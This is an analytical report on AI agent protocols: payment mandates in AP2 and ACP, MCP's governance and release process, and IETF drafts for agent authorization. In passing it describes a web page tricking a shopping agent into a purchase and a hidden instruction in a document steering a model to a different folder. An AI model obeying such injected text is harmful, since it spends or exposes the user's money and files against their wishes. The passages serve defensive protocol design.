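If a web page tricks the agent into choosing a $400 pair, the credential provider refuses to release the credential, because the price exceeds the limit in a document the user signed. This check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. But if the page steers the agent towards an ugly $119 pair at an allowed shop, the purchase goes through.

If the user asks for the shoes "by Friday", the mandate's `exp` field, which sets when the mandate expires, can stop the agent from buying them on Saturday but can't ensure that they arrive by Friday. The user would need a separate limit on the delivery date, which developers can add to AP2 if they define its format and how to check it.

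AP2 recommends, but does not require, that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. A later expiry gives the agent more time than it needs to spend the money. AP2 also forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless its previous attempt was rejected, so that it can't buy the same item from three shops. This rule relies on the agent to follow it, so a cautious credential provider would keep its own record of which mandates the agent has used.

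AP2 sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, the payment processor and, if there is one, the card network. It sends the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop therefore does not need to know that the user would have paid up to $120, and knowing this might tempt it to raise the price.

AP2 relies on another protocol, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), to carry the order. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* puts the Checkout Mandate in a field called `ap2.checkout_mandate` and the Payment Mandate in the credential attached to the payment method. A seller that already uses UCP can thus add mandates without switching checkout systems.

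### The limited token in ACP

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published ACP in September 2025 to let people buy things in ChatGPT. In its original design, the user confirms an order in the app, and a payment company then issues a token that the seller can charge once. The token's allowance limits how much the seller can charge, for which order and until when. The seller never receives the user's card number.

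| Limit | AP2 v0.2, with the user absent | ACP's original design |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Budget in the open Payment Mandate | `max_amount` and `currency` |
| Seller | Allowed merchants in the open Checkout Mandate | `merchant_id` |
| Order | Acceptable items, then `checkout_hash` for the finished order | `checkout_session_id` |
| Expiry | `exp` | `expires_at` |
| User's presence | The closed mandates have the agent's signature instead of the user's | Not in the allowance |

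Under ACP's original design, the agent in the shoe example would have to find a pair and then ask the user to confirm the purchase. The token would cover the $112 order, and the $120 budget would exist only in the conversation. This is safer if the user reads the confirmation, but it doesn't help someone who wants the agent to buy the shoes while they're asleep.

The payment company enforces the limit on an ACP token by refusing any charge above it. An AP2 mandate also gives other companies evidence they can check for themselves, including evidence of whether the user approved the final order or only a set of limits. This evidence matters most if the user later denies agreeing to the purchase.

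### Why payment protocols state limits that MCP leaves out

When a cardholder disputes a charge, card-network rules help determine whether the seller or the card's issuer bears the loss. Online sellers often pay for fraud unless the buyer has completed an extra identity check, so they have good reason to want proof of the user's consent. No comparable system assigns the loss when an MCP server deletes the wrong file, though the customer may complain to the server's operator.

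AP2 specifies how to check mandates and receipts as evidence in a dispute, but it doesn't change who pays. It also leaves out how disputes are resolved and how long companies must keep the records. A signed mandate for shoes under $120 would help a seller show that the user agreed to the purchase, but whether that is enough depends on the card network's rules and the law.

The card networks can also make limits useful, because their members already have to follow common rules. American Express and Mastercard were among AP2's first supporters. A card payment needs the cooperation of several companies, any of which can refuse. With an MCP tool call, the server often performs the action alone, so if it ignores a limit, no one else can stop it.

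Payments are also a narrow kind of task. Almost every purchase has a price, a currency, a seller and a date, so a protocol can define these fields once for millions of shops. MCP, by contrast, has to cover actions such as deleting files, posting messages and restarting servers, which have few limits in common. A maximum of 120 dollars is clear for a purchase, but on a file server a maximum of 120 could refer to files, folders or megabytes.

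This explains why MCP has no universal budget field, but not why it lacks structured limits altogether. AGNTCY's sketch uses an existing OAuth format, Rich Authorization Requests, that can express permission to restart one named service. MCP could adopt such a format and let developers in each field agree on the details, as payment companies have done. These developers would have less incentive to agree than payment companies, since a shared format requires some work from every developer and mainly benefits users whose agents make mistakes.

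Payment protocols haven't solved the problem of long chains either. Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. If the agent in the shoe example hired a specialist in running shoes, the specialist couldn't use the open mandates, because they contain the first agent's key. This is a sensible default, but it means the user would have to sign new mandates for the specialist or let the first agent make the purchase.

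### How widely companies use these protocols

The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reported in April 2026 that more than 150 organizations supported A2A, up from just over 50 a year earlier. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) adds that Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud platforms, and that companies use it in supply chains and financial services.

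Support for A2A doesn't always mean use. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. The group is small, and A2A may be more common among companies that sell business software than among AI firms. Still, the finding suggests that A2A is much further than MCP from being a de facto standard. Upgrades have also been slow. Eon's agents still used version 0.3 in August, five months after version 1.0, and the JavaScript SDK for version 1.0 took four months to appear.

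When Google launched AP2 in September 2025, it announced more than 60 supporting organisations, including PayPal, Etsy and Coinbase. The Linux Foundation gave the same figure seven months later. Neither announcement included a count of purchases, so the figure is evidence of the payments industry's interest in AP2, but not of how often agents use it to pay. *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, a guide for merchants from the payment processor Worldline, describes preparing for AP2 now as a strategic advantage, which suggests that many merchants have not yet adopted it.

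### Who can revise each protocol

In August 2026, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP and whose backers include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) first reported the move. According to Ghumare, A2A keeps its own steering meetings and version policy there.

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* sets out the rules for its Technical Steering Committee in force in March 2026. Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each appoint one of the committee's eight members. Half the members make a quorum, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies can pass a change at a meeting of four. Passing a change by electronic vote takes five. Anyone can contribute proposals, but users and smaller companies have no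 vote.

Under the same rules, the committee is to choose a new way of selecting its members about 18 months after the project began, or around December 2026 if the count starts with the move to the Linux Foundation. The committee also decides which extensions become official. To become official, AGNTCY's permission for a single task, for example, would need a working implementation, evidence of developer interest, committed maintainers and a majority vote. Until then, two companies can agree to use it, but a third company's agent may ignore it.

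It is less clear who will control AP2 in the future. Google started the protocol, and the unofficial guide agentpaymentsprotocol.eu links it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for standards that replace passwords. The version 0.2 specification doesn't state who approves changes. It lets developers add new kinds of limits and payment methods without waiting for a new version. However, a limit protects the user only if the companies checking the mandate understand it.

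OpenAI and Stripe created ACP and initially controlled its specification. Both had a commercial interest in the purchases ACP made possible. Other companies could read the specification and build on it, but a seller that wanted a field for the user's budget, or for whether the user was present, would have had to persuade OpenAI and Stripe to add it.

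## Who can change MCP

MCP has open procedures for revising the protocol, but two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have final authority under the governance rules in force in December 2026. Six Core Maintainers steer the specification and vote on proposed changes. A larger group of Maintainers looks after particular parts of the project, such as an SDK or the documentation.

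### The powers of the two Lead Maintainers

A Lead Maintainer can veto any decision by the other maintainers. The Leads also appoint and remove Core Maintainers. The Core Maintainers can nominate a new colleague by majority vote, but the Leads have to approve the choice and can also appoint someone without a nomination. Seats belong to people rather than companies, so maintainers who change jobs keep them. There are no term limits, and a Lead holds the role for life.

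Open source projects call this role "benevolent dictator for life", and the governance page compares MCP's structure to Python's. But Python's founder gave up the role in 2018, and the language's core developers now elect a steering council.

Under the Model Context Protocol Contributor Ladder, which defines each role, the Leads are supposed to act only on contested governance decisions or when the Core Maintainers can't reach a decision. The project also expects them to explain their reasoning in public. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks, and all maintainer groups have to record their decisions on a shared Discord server.

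If one Lead leaves, the other chooses a successor. If both leave, the Core Maintainers have 30 days to appoint a successor by majority vote, and until then they run the project by two-thirds vote. Soria Parra (2025) wrote and sponsored these rules in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*. He considered open elections but rejected them as slow and potentially disruptive during a change of leadership.

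Justin Spahr-Summers was the second Lead at that time but has since stepped back. In 2026 Soria Parra announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that Delimarsky, until then a Core Maintainer, would join him as a Lead. Both work for Anthropic.

### Whether one company could amend the rules

Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules. The proposal must be open for comment for at least five days, and two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must then approve it in a recorded vote. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally houses MCP, must also agree.

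The governance page lists the maintainers without their employers. According to Soria Parra's announcement, Clare Liguori, a Core Maintainer, works at Amazon Web Services. According to Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Paul Carleton works at Anthropic and Nick Cooper at OpenAI. The employers of the other three, Peter Alexander, Caitie McCaffrey and Kurtis Van Gent, are harder to confirm, so Anthropic's share of the votes can only be given as a range.

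The number of voters is also slightly unclear. The page lists six Core Maintainers but also includes the Leads in that group, which would make eight. Eight seems more likely, because the Contributor Ladder gives Leads every privilege of a Core Maintainer, including the vote.

| | Counting six | Counting eight |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to pass an amendment | 4 | 6 |
| Votes needed to block one | 3 | 3 |
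| Anthropic staff, confirmed | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic staff, if the other three also work there | 4 | 6 |
| Amazon Web Services staff, confirmed | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI staff, confirmed | 1 | 1 |

The confirmed Anthropic employees need three more votes to pass an amendment, whichever count applies. Anthropic's employees could pass one without outside support only if Alexander, McCaffrey and Van Gent all work for the company too.

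Blocking an amendment is much easier. Three of the eight voters are confirmed Anthropic employees, enough to defeat one. They don't even need to vote, because one of the two Leads has to propose any amendment. OpenAI and Amazon Web Services staff would need a third vote to block an amendment, and they can't propose one.

The Leads choose the voters, which also weakens the two-thirds threshold. If they appointed seven like-minded Core Maintainers, three votes out of eight would become ten out of fifteen, exactly two-thirds. That would be hard to do quietly because the Contributor Ladder commits the project to keeping the group small. LF Projects could still refuse the amendment.

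LF Projects has this power only over governance and has no vote on changes to the protocol, where Anthropic's position is stronger. Either Lead can veto a change that every other maintainer supports. SEP-2148, the Model Context Protocol proposal that created the Contributor Ladder, also lets a Lead act alone where Core Maintainers would need several approvals, so a Lead could probably push a change through too.

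The rules on succession may now be easier to change than MCP's other governance rules. Soria Parra wrote them for the governance document, where an amendment needs approval from LF Projects and two-thirds of the Core Maintainers. They now appear in the Contributor Ladder, which maintainers can change through an ordinary process proposal. LF Projects therefore no longer has to approve changes to how MCP replaces a Lead, unless the project still treats succession as part of its governance structure.

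### What the donation to the Linux Foundation changed

The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP to the foundation, the payments company Block contributed the agent goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents.

The donation gave MCP a legal home outside Anthropic. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, and new code and specification text is normally released under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Documentation has a similarly open licence. So no single company can withdraw the specification or start charging for it.

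MCP also gained resources. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, its projects get paid GitHub and Cloudflare services, data about their contributors and a place at its events. The money comes from members, which pay according to their tier. These are the dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation, as listed by the Agentic AI Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Voice in the AAIF |
|---|---|---|
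| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board |
| Gold | $200,000 | An elected seat that all Gold members share |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can nominate people to committees |
| Associate, for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | Free | No vote and no seat on the board |

The Agentic AI Foundation has eight Platinum members, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no Platinum places are left. On an earlier version of its membership page, the foundation promised these companies influence over its strategy, its budget and the approval of new projects. Each also has a representative on the Technical Committee, which reviews proposed projects. The foundation admits a project if more than half of that committee votes for it and the Governing Board then agrees.

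On a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) mailing list the day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho called this "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied that the W3C and the Eclipse Foundation charge fees too. The criticism is fair of the foundation, but a Platinum membership doesn't buy a vote on MCP. MCP's governance rules give the board no part in deciding on proposals, and the Leads and Core Maintainers kept the technical authority they had before the donation.

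Money can still have an indirect effect. The board decides what to spend on and which rival or complementary projects join. Some people also have roles in both bodies. Cooper, for example, votes on MCP's specification and appears on the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon Web Services, and its treasurer works for Google.

### How the July 2026 release reached developers

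The removal of sessions, the biggest change in the July 2026 release, took just over thirteen months from proposal to release. The Model Context Protocol index dates the proposal to make MCP stateless to 18 June 2025. The maintainers published a plan in December 2025, and a companion proposal to drop session identifiers followed in March 2026.

On 21 May the maintainers locked the release candidate, a near-final text for others to test. Developers had ten weeks to try it on real workloads and report problems, according to the Model Context Protocol announcement. During that time the project released beta versions of its Python, TypeScript, Go and C# SDKs, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. At least one detail changed before the final release. In the May announcement, a server requested more input with a result marked `inputRequired`, but the final release uses `input_required`.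 Programs treat these as different values, so a developer who had copied the May example would have had to correct it.

The final specification appeared on 28 July, and all four of those SDKs were ready the same day. They belong to Tier 1, the project's highest level of support. According to the Model Context Protocol announcement, Amazon's service for hosting agents and Cloudflare's agent SDK already supported the new version. Anthropic, which started MCP, announced only that support was "being rolled out" across Claude.

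Companies outside the maintainer group also have some power, because they choose when to adopt a revision. If the companies behind the largest hosts had refused to drop sessions, server developers would have had to keep supporting sessions. A company with a popular host has more of this power than a small developer who relies on an official SDK, because it can delay adoption for much longer.

### Roots and the vocabulary of permission

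The same release deprecated Roots, which clients used to tell servers which folders were relevant to the user's work. A deprecated feature still works, but new software shouldn't rely on it, and the maintainers may later remove it.

Suppose a user opens a folder called `budget-2027` in a code editor connected to a local file server. With Roots, the editor could send the server the folder's address in a form every MCP server could recognise, and send a new address when the user opened another project. The user chose the folder by opening it, and the editor, as host, passed that choice on.

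The message didn't lock anything, because a careless or dishonest server could read files elsewhere if the operating system allowed it. But it gave hosts and servers a common way to express "work here". The release candidate announcement lists three replacements, and each leaves the choice of folder to someone else:

- **Tool parameters.** The folder becomes an input to each tool call, so the model normally fills it in. If a hidden instruction in a document misleads the model, it can name a different folder.
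- **Resource URIs.** The server gives its files addresses, and the client asks for them by address. The server's developer therefore determines what is on offer.
- **Server configuration.** Whoever installs the server sets the folder in advance. This can be the strictest of the three if the server enforces the setting, but it doesn't follow the user from one project to the next.

A developer can build a safe file server with any of these. But a host's developer who wants to limit ten servers to `budget-2027` can no longer plan to do it with one standard message, and has to find out how to set the limit on each server.

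The maintainers deprecated Roots, Logging and Sampling because few developers used them, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal, SEP-2577. Sampling let a server request text from the host's model. According to the proposal, the three features didn't become optional extensions because software has to behave as if an extension doesn't exist unless both sides support it, and adding that logic to existing SDKs would have been complex and error-prone. The release was generally meant to make the core protocol smaller and clearer, according to an Agentic AI Foundation article.

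Roots also depended on servers sending requests to clients, which no longer fits the stateless design. The July version already omits the standalone request for a list of roots. According to the documentation for the official MCP Python SDK, a server can still request the list, but only inside the result used to request more input from a client.

The proposal to deprecate Roots dates from 14 April 2026, and the maintainers locked the release candidate 37 days later. Someone who cared about folder limits but didn't follow the project's discussions could easily have missed the proposal. They could still have objected during the ten weeks of testing, but by then they would have had to argue for removing a change already in the text.

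### The twelve-month rule

Until 2026, maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) retired features case by case. They removed message batching, for example, with no warning period. The protocol's deprecation policy, SEP-2596, requires at least twelve months between the release that deprecates a feature and the feature's removal. Real Python (2026) called this more warning than the MCP ecosystem had offered before.

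For Roots, the twelve months end on 28 July 2027. A feature can be removed only in a new version, and the first one after that date is planned for 28 September 2027, so Roots should stay in MCP at least until then. It may stay much longer, because removal is optional.

A proposal to deprecate a feature has to give at least one of three reasons: another feature covers the same uses, the feature creates a risk that maintainers can't fix in place, or hardly anyone uses it. The third is hard to check because the project has no shared usage data and relies on SDK maintainers to judge how widely developers use a feature. Their judgment is a reasonable basis for retiring an obscure message type, but a weaker one for retiring a feature that limits access, because a small group of users may depend on it heavily without the maintainers knowing.

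The Core Maintainers can shorten the period to as little as ninety days if attackers are already exploiting a feature or a published security advisory covers it. A Lead can veto any decision under the policy.

The policy lets the maintainers remove a deprecated feature without a second proposal, although the May announcement had promised a separate one for the removal of Roots, Sampling or Logging. SEP-2596 argues that the community has already had its debate by the time a feature is deprecated, so a second debate would only add procedure. But a year of use may reveal problems that nobody foresaw, and the Core Maintainers will decide whether to reopen the question.

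The rule also didn't cover everything in the release that introduced it. The maintainers removed sessions, the opening handshake and the `ping` message outright from the July version, so developers whose servers relied on sessions got no twelve-month period. Because the rule didn't cover these removals, the Model Context Protocol list of deprecated features is accurate in stating that nothing has been removed "under this policy" so far. The maintainers presented the removal as a clean break that they don't expect to repeat, and existing software can keep using the older version of MCP.

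MCP's announcements haven't always matched the policy either. The July release post gave HTTP+SSE, an older way of connecting to remote servers, a "year-long offramp". The list of deprecated features gives it three months from the date the policy became final, because the maintainers had already called it deprecated long before.

### Fixed release dates and narrower groups

In November 2026 the project moved to two releases a year, on the last Tuesday of March and September. Model Context Protocol's announcement sets out a calendar that counts back from each date:

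| Time before release | What happens |
|---|---|
| 8 months | Planning begins |
| 6 months | Core Maintainers start reviewing proposals |
| 2.5 months | Soft freeze: every accepted proposal must be final, and only corrections can follow |
| 1.5 months | Tier 1 SDKs appear in beta |
| 1 month | Hard freeze: only critical fixes, each with a full Core Maintainer vote |

A proposal that misses the soft freeze waits for the next release. For the version due on 30 March 2027, the freeze is around mid-January. Three Release Managers keep the work on schedule, but the Core Maintainers still decide which proposals get in.

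The calendar helps outsiders most, because maintainers already knew from their meetings what was coming. If it had applied to Roots, the proposal would still have met the deadline, but critics would have known when the deadline was.

Smaller groups now do more of the drafting. Working Groups write proposals and software, while Interest Groups only describe problems. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol roadmap made these groups the main way to develop the protocol. Working Groups now sort the proposals in their own field, and their leaders can close a proposal that doesn't fit the group's plans, though its author can appeal to the Core Maintainers.

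Lane (2026), in *I Mapped Every MCP Working Group, Interest Group, And Extension*, reports that the Agents Working Group became an Interest Group on 16 October. Its members can still point out what agents need from MCP, but a separate Working Group has to turn those needs into a proposal.

The Core Maintainers also steer the work through MCP's roadmap. According to the August version, proposals in its five priority areas get faster review and have the best chance of acceptance. Other proposals aren't rejected automatically, but they get whatever reviewing time is left.

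### Open stewardship or control by a few employers

People who see MCP as an open project can point to what outsiders have added to it. Amazon Web Services contributed the extension for long-running tasks, and Parecki of Okta proposed the method behind Enterprise-Managed Authorization. MCP Apps, which lets servers show interactive pages inside a conversation, combined work by OpenAI with a community project called MCP-UI. Some employees of Anthropic's closest competitors vote on the specification. Those companies probably would not invest in MCP if they thought Anthropic would use it against them.

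Nalley credits the foundation for some of this, saying the partnership on MCP Apps was possible because MCP had moved to neutral governance. But the project's index dates the MCP Apps proposal to 21 November 2025, more than two weeks before the AAIF existed. The two companies may have known that the donation was coming, but they had evidently started cooperating under the old arrangement.

The other reading starts from the Leads' formal powers. The two Leads work for the same company and hold their positions for life. They can block any change and choose who votes on the rest. One of them wrote the rules for replacing himself and later picked the other Lead. They need not be acting in bad faith, and may simply share their employer's view of what an agent should be able to do and how often it should ask for permission.

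SEP-2148 names "organizational capture" as a risk and sets out safeguards, but they are strongest at the lowest level. To become a Member, the first formal role, a contributor needs either two sponsors from different organisations or one sponsor who is a Core or Lead Maintainer. The next role up, Maintainer, needs only one sponsor and the Core Maintainers' approval. A Core Maintainer who settles a dispute inside a Working Group can't share an employer with either side, but no such rule applies to a Lead Maintainer's veto.

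The final safeguard is the right to fork MCP, or copy the specification and develop it separately. The Apache licence allows this, though the new version would probably need another name because LF Projects has rules on the use of its projects' trademarks. But a fork is only useful if both hosts and servers support it. Server developers would have to follow if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI adopted a fork together, while hardly any host would support one with stricter approval rules written by a group of small companies or privacy advocates.

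The threat of a fork therefore constrains Anthropic mainly on matters its large competitors care about, such as scaling and company logins. Those competitors have much less reason to fight over a warning before a deletion, since their own products benefit from fewer interruptions. On such questions, it matters more that formal power is concentrated and that the people who could check it work for companies with similar interests.

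### What voice users and public bodies have

Neither users nor public bodies have a formal vote in MCP or the AAIF. The AAIF had 190 members in May 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists the US Army, the government of New South Wales, Sandia National Laboratories and Consumer Reports among the new members. All four joined as Associates, so they can suggest working groups and take part in the community but have no vote or board seat. In *A Stronger Voice*, Pineda (2026) promises members a role in leading working groups and steering the foundation, but most of those opportunities come with the paid tiers.

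Seats in MCP belong to individuals, so a civil servant or a consumer advocate could in principle become a Core Maintainer. The Contributor Ladder says that those who choose candidates should consider whether the group reflects the range of MCP's adopters. It mentions companies that run MCP in production but not the people whose files and accounts agents use.

Anyone can still comment and try to get a rule changed. When the project introduced formal proposals in July 2025, its announcement said "anyone" could propose changes by opening an issue on GitHub. Proposals are now suggested edits to the specification's files, and under the Contributor Ladder only Members open those.

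Suppose Consumer Reports wanted MCP to require human approval before an agent deletes anything, instead of only recommending it. The organization would first have to persuade an existing Member to submit the change or have an employee become a Member, which requires two to three months of participation in the project, an accepted contribution and sponsors. The proposal would then need the backing of a Working Group or the Core Maintainers. It might wait a long time for a review because none of the five priority areas is about approving tool calls.

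If the employee started in December 2026 and took the ordinary route, the rule would miss the January freeze and could appear in September 2027 at the earliest. It would need acceptance by the Core Maintainers and no objection from either Lead. Consumer Reports could argue its case at every stage but would have no vote.

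## The part played by formal standards bodies and governments

MCP's maintainers control its text, but many of its authorization rules come from other organizations, mainly the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). MCP's authorization page lists ten specifications it builds on. Six are finished IETF standards, two come from the OpenID Foundation, and two, OAuth 2.1 and Client ID Metadata Documents (CIMD), are IETF drafts that may still change. The enterprise extension depends on a third draft, which defines the ID-JAG.

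### Building on unfinished standards

MCP's rules require authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which is an IETF draft. IETF drafts expire after six months at most, and under the IETF's standard notice it is "inappropriate" to cite one except as work in progress.

In practice this carries little risk. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) combines OAuth 2.0, which dates from 2012, with later security advice, and drops features that proved insecure. It adds no new behaviour, according to IETF minutes (2025), so a developer can find most of its content in finished standards.

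CIMD is riskier because it introduces a new way for clients to identify themselves. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025), the proposal to add CIMD to MCP, acknowledged that the draft might change and that few services besides the social network Bluesky had adopted it. But it pointed out that the method CIMD would replace still caused developers trouble, even though that method was a finished standard.

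### How a web address replaces registration

An authorization server needs the identity of the application requesting access and the address where it should send the authorization code. Traditionally, a developer registers the application with each server in advance. This doesn't suit MCP, because a user may connect an assistant to a server that didn't exist when the developer released the assistant.

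The older automatic method makes the server store a record for each client that registers, decide when to delete it, and trust whatever the client claims about itself. CIMD replaces these records with one public file:

1. The assistant's developer publishes a file at an address such as `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`. It contains the assistant's name, its permitted return addresses and the file's own address.
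2. The assistant sends the user to the authorization server and gives the file's address as its ID.
3. The authorization server fetches the file. It checks that the address inside matches the ID exactly and that the file lists the return address in the request.
4. The user sees a consent screen with the assistant's name and, if the server follows the draft's recommendation, the domain that hosts the file.

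The same file works for every authorization server that supports the method. A server's operator can accept any client, or only those from domains it trusts. Parecki and Smith (2026) suggest in *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* that a server could also show an extra warning to the first 100 people who authorize a new client.

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) recommends that a client first use any registration it already has with the server, then CIMD, then the older automatic method, and ask the user for the registration details only if all of these fail.

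The file is evidence of who controls a domain, but it doesn't show whether they are honest. A scammer can publish a file with a well-known assistant's name and their own return address. The screen may also show the scammer's domain, which gives the user some protection. If a developer lets a domain lapse, whoever buys it can take over the client's identity.

A malicious program on the user's computer can also impersonate a desktop assistant by giving the real assistant's file address as its ID and listening at the same local return address. The user then sees the correct name and domain, but the malicious program receives the code. Carleton and Parecki left a full solution outside their proposal and noted that the older method has the same problem.

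### How use of a draft shapes the final standard

Carleton and Parecki made their proposal on 7 July 2025, when CIMD was still a personal draft. The IETF's OAuth working group adopted the draft on 8 October, according to IETF's *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2025). At the group's November meeting, Parecki presented the Model Context Protocol as a use case and said its next release would cite the draft. That release, published on 25 November, recommended CIMD.

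MCP thus gave the draft a large group of potential users before the IETF had finished it. Developers who try a draft help find its faults, but each new user also makes it harder to change. The current draft already lets a client's return addresses be on a different domain from its file because an older system, Solid-OIDC, commonly allowed this. Parecki and Smith acknowledge that without restrictions on return addresses, one client may more easily impersonate another.

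The IETF can still make changes that MCP's developers have to follow. MCP's July 2026 text cites the first working-group version of CIMD, and by November the IETF had reached its fourth. In that version, a client should use a new field, `token_endpoint_auth_methods_supported`, to declare how it proves its identity. MCP's example file uses the older field, which servers may read but don't have to. The November draft also requires an authorization server to identify itself in its response, while MCP only recommends this for now. A developer who follows MCP's text could therefore build software that doesn't fully meet the current draft.

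Parecki is an author of all three IETF drafts that MCP relies on, and wrote or co-wrote the MCP proposals to adopt two of them. This makes the documents easier to keep consistent. It also makes the IETF's review less independent of MCP than it might appear, although other members of the working group can object.

### A token that names the person and the agent

Earlier sections described records that identify an employee and an application but not the particular agent that acted. OAuth already has fields that can separate them. Suppose Maria asks an assistant to correct a budget, and the assistant starts an agent for the job. The agent's access token could contain:

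```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "budget-agent-7" },
  "aud": "https://files.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "files:read files:write"
}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the agent is using, `act` is the agent, and `aud` is the token's audience. The fields don't settle how an authorization server learns which agent is asking. A draft that McGuinness, one of the ID-JAG's authors, submitted to the IETF would fill this gap. Applied to Maria's budget, it would work roughly like this:

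1. The assistant sends the authorization server a signed statement that identifies the agent it has started.
2. The authorization server checks the statement and Maria's permission, then issues a token that names both.
3. The file server checks the token on each request and can log both names. It could also allow Maria to delete files herself but refuse the same request from her agent.
4. If the agent starts a second agent, that one gets its own token, which can record the chain back to Maria.

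With such tokens, an investigator could tell which of Maria's agents changed the budget. The tokens wouldn't show whether Maria had approved that change or had only approved the connection. They would also depend on the assistant to identify its agents honestly.

At an OAuth meeting in June 2026, George Fletcher argued that agents need a more capable mechanism than these two names, according to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026). Dick Hardt, an author of OAuth 2.1, went further and argued that OAuth lacks the right foundation. His alternative, AAuth, which had three deployments at the time, ties an agent's requests to a "mission", the larger goal they serve.

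Another draft, which the OAuth group discussed in November 2025, deals with permissions that accumulate. The client would receive a delegation token, which servers don't accept on its own, and use its own key to make narrower access tokens from that token. An assistant with permission to read, edit and delete files could then send a read-only token when it opens a document. This would help if an attacker stole the read-only token, but less if the attacker took over the client, which could still make a token that allows deletion.

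### Thirty-two drafts and too few reviewers

These proposals have to compete for attention. Fletcher had used Claude to find and sort the IETF drafts on agents and delegation from the previous six months, and counted 32, seven of them mainly about how delegation works. Fletcher found 32 too many for one person to process, and worried that the same three people would end up doing all the work. The group's chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, said existing documents would come first and new ones needed people willing to implement them.

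Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's appearance on its website doesn't mean the IETF has approved it. The IETF's June list, *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)*, separates the working group's own drafts from 46 related ones, which include proposals on revoking an agent's access and recording evidence of authorization. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply existing standards to agents instead of inventing new ones. Its six authors come from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta.

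Three days after the June meeting, the IETF updated the OAuth group's charter, *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), to cover authorization for agents that act for users, including across several organisations. This makes the subject part of the group's official work but doesn't commit it to any particular proposal. The IETF's *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* proposes a group to work on tracing an action to a user and an agent.

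Engineers from companies including Huawei, Cisco, Nokia and Alibaba proposed a broader working group on communication between agents, and the proposal met a mixed response in Vienna on 23 July. In a non-binding show of hands, 154 people supported forming the group and 51 opposed it, according to the IETF's draft *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). But 124 people thought the proposed scope was wrong, and only 38 thought it was right. While 137 people offered to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the resulting protocols.

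One participant asked why the MCP and A2A communities, whose protocols already work at scale, would rebuild them on an IETF foundation. The minutes record no ready answer from the proposal's supporters, though one reported that someone from MCP had suggested changes to the charter.

### Consultations, guidance and binding rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has mostly asked questions so far. On 5 February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), on a possible project to demonstrate how existing identity standards can apply to agents. On 17 February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. A separate request for information on agent security closed on 9 March (National Law Review, *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

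The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a talk by one of its authors, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In November, nine months after the paper appeared, the notice still described the demonstration project as "planned". The wider initiative also aims to support community-developed open-source protocols, according to *Who Is That Agent?*, a personal blog post by shiwani42. NIST therefore seems more likely to show companies how to use protocols such as MCP than to write a rival protocol.

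The EU's AI Act is binding but, as adopted in 2024, has no separate category for agents. An agent that ranks job applicants can fall under the Act because of what it does, whichever protocol it uses. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers, but MCP is not a harmonised standard. The OAuth group's charter mentions coordination with the EU only on digital identity wallets, for which the EU wants stable versions of the IETF's documents.

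| Document | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security guidance for OAuth 2.0 | Published guidance, not specific to agents | Final since January 2025 |
| OAuth 2.1 | Draft standard | Due to go to the IETF's steering group in December 2026 |
| CIMD | Draft standard | Fourth working-group version, November 2026 |
| NIST request for information on agent security | Consultation | Closed 9 March 2026 |
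| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Consultation | Closed 2 April 2026; project planned |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Adopted in 2024; no separate category for agents |

### How the IETF and MCP compare

| | MCP | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | CIMD took less than five months from proposal to release | OAuth 2.1 has been a working-group draft since July 2020 |
| Who can submit a proposal | Members of the project | Anyone |
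| Who decides | Core Maintainers, with a veto for either Lead | Chairs judge whether there is rough consensus, and a steering group approves the result |
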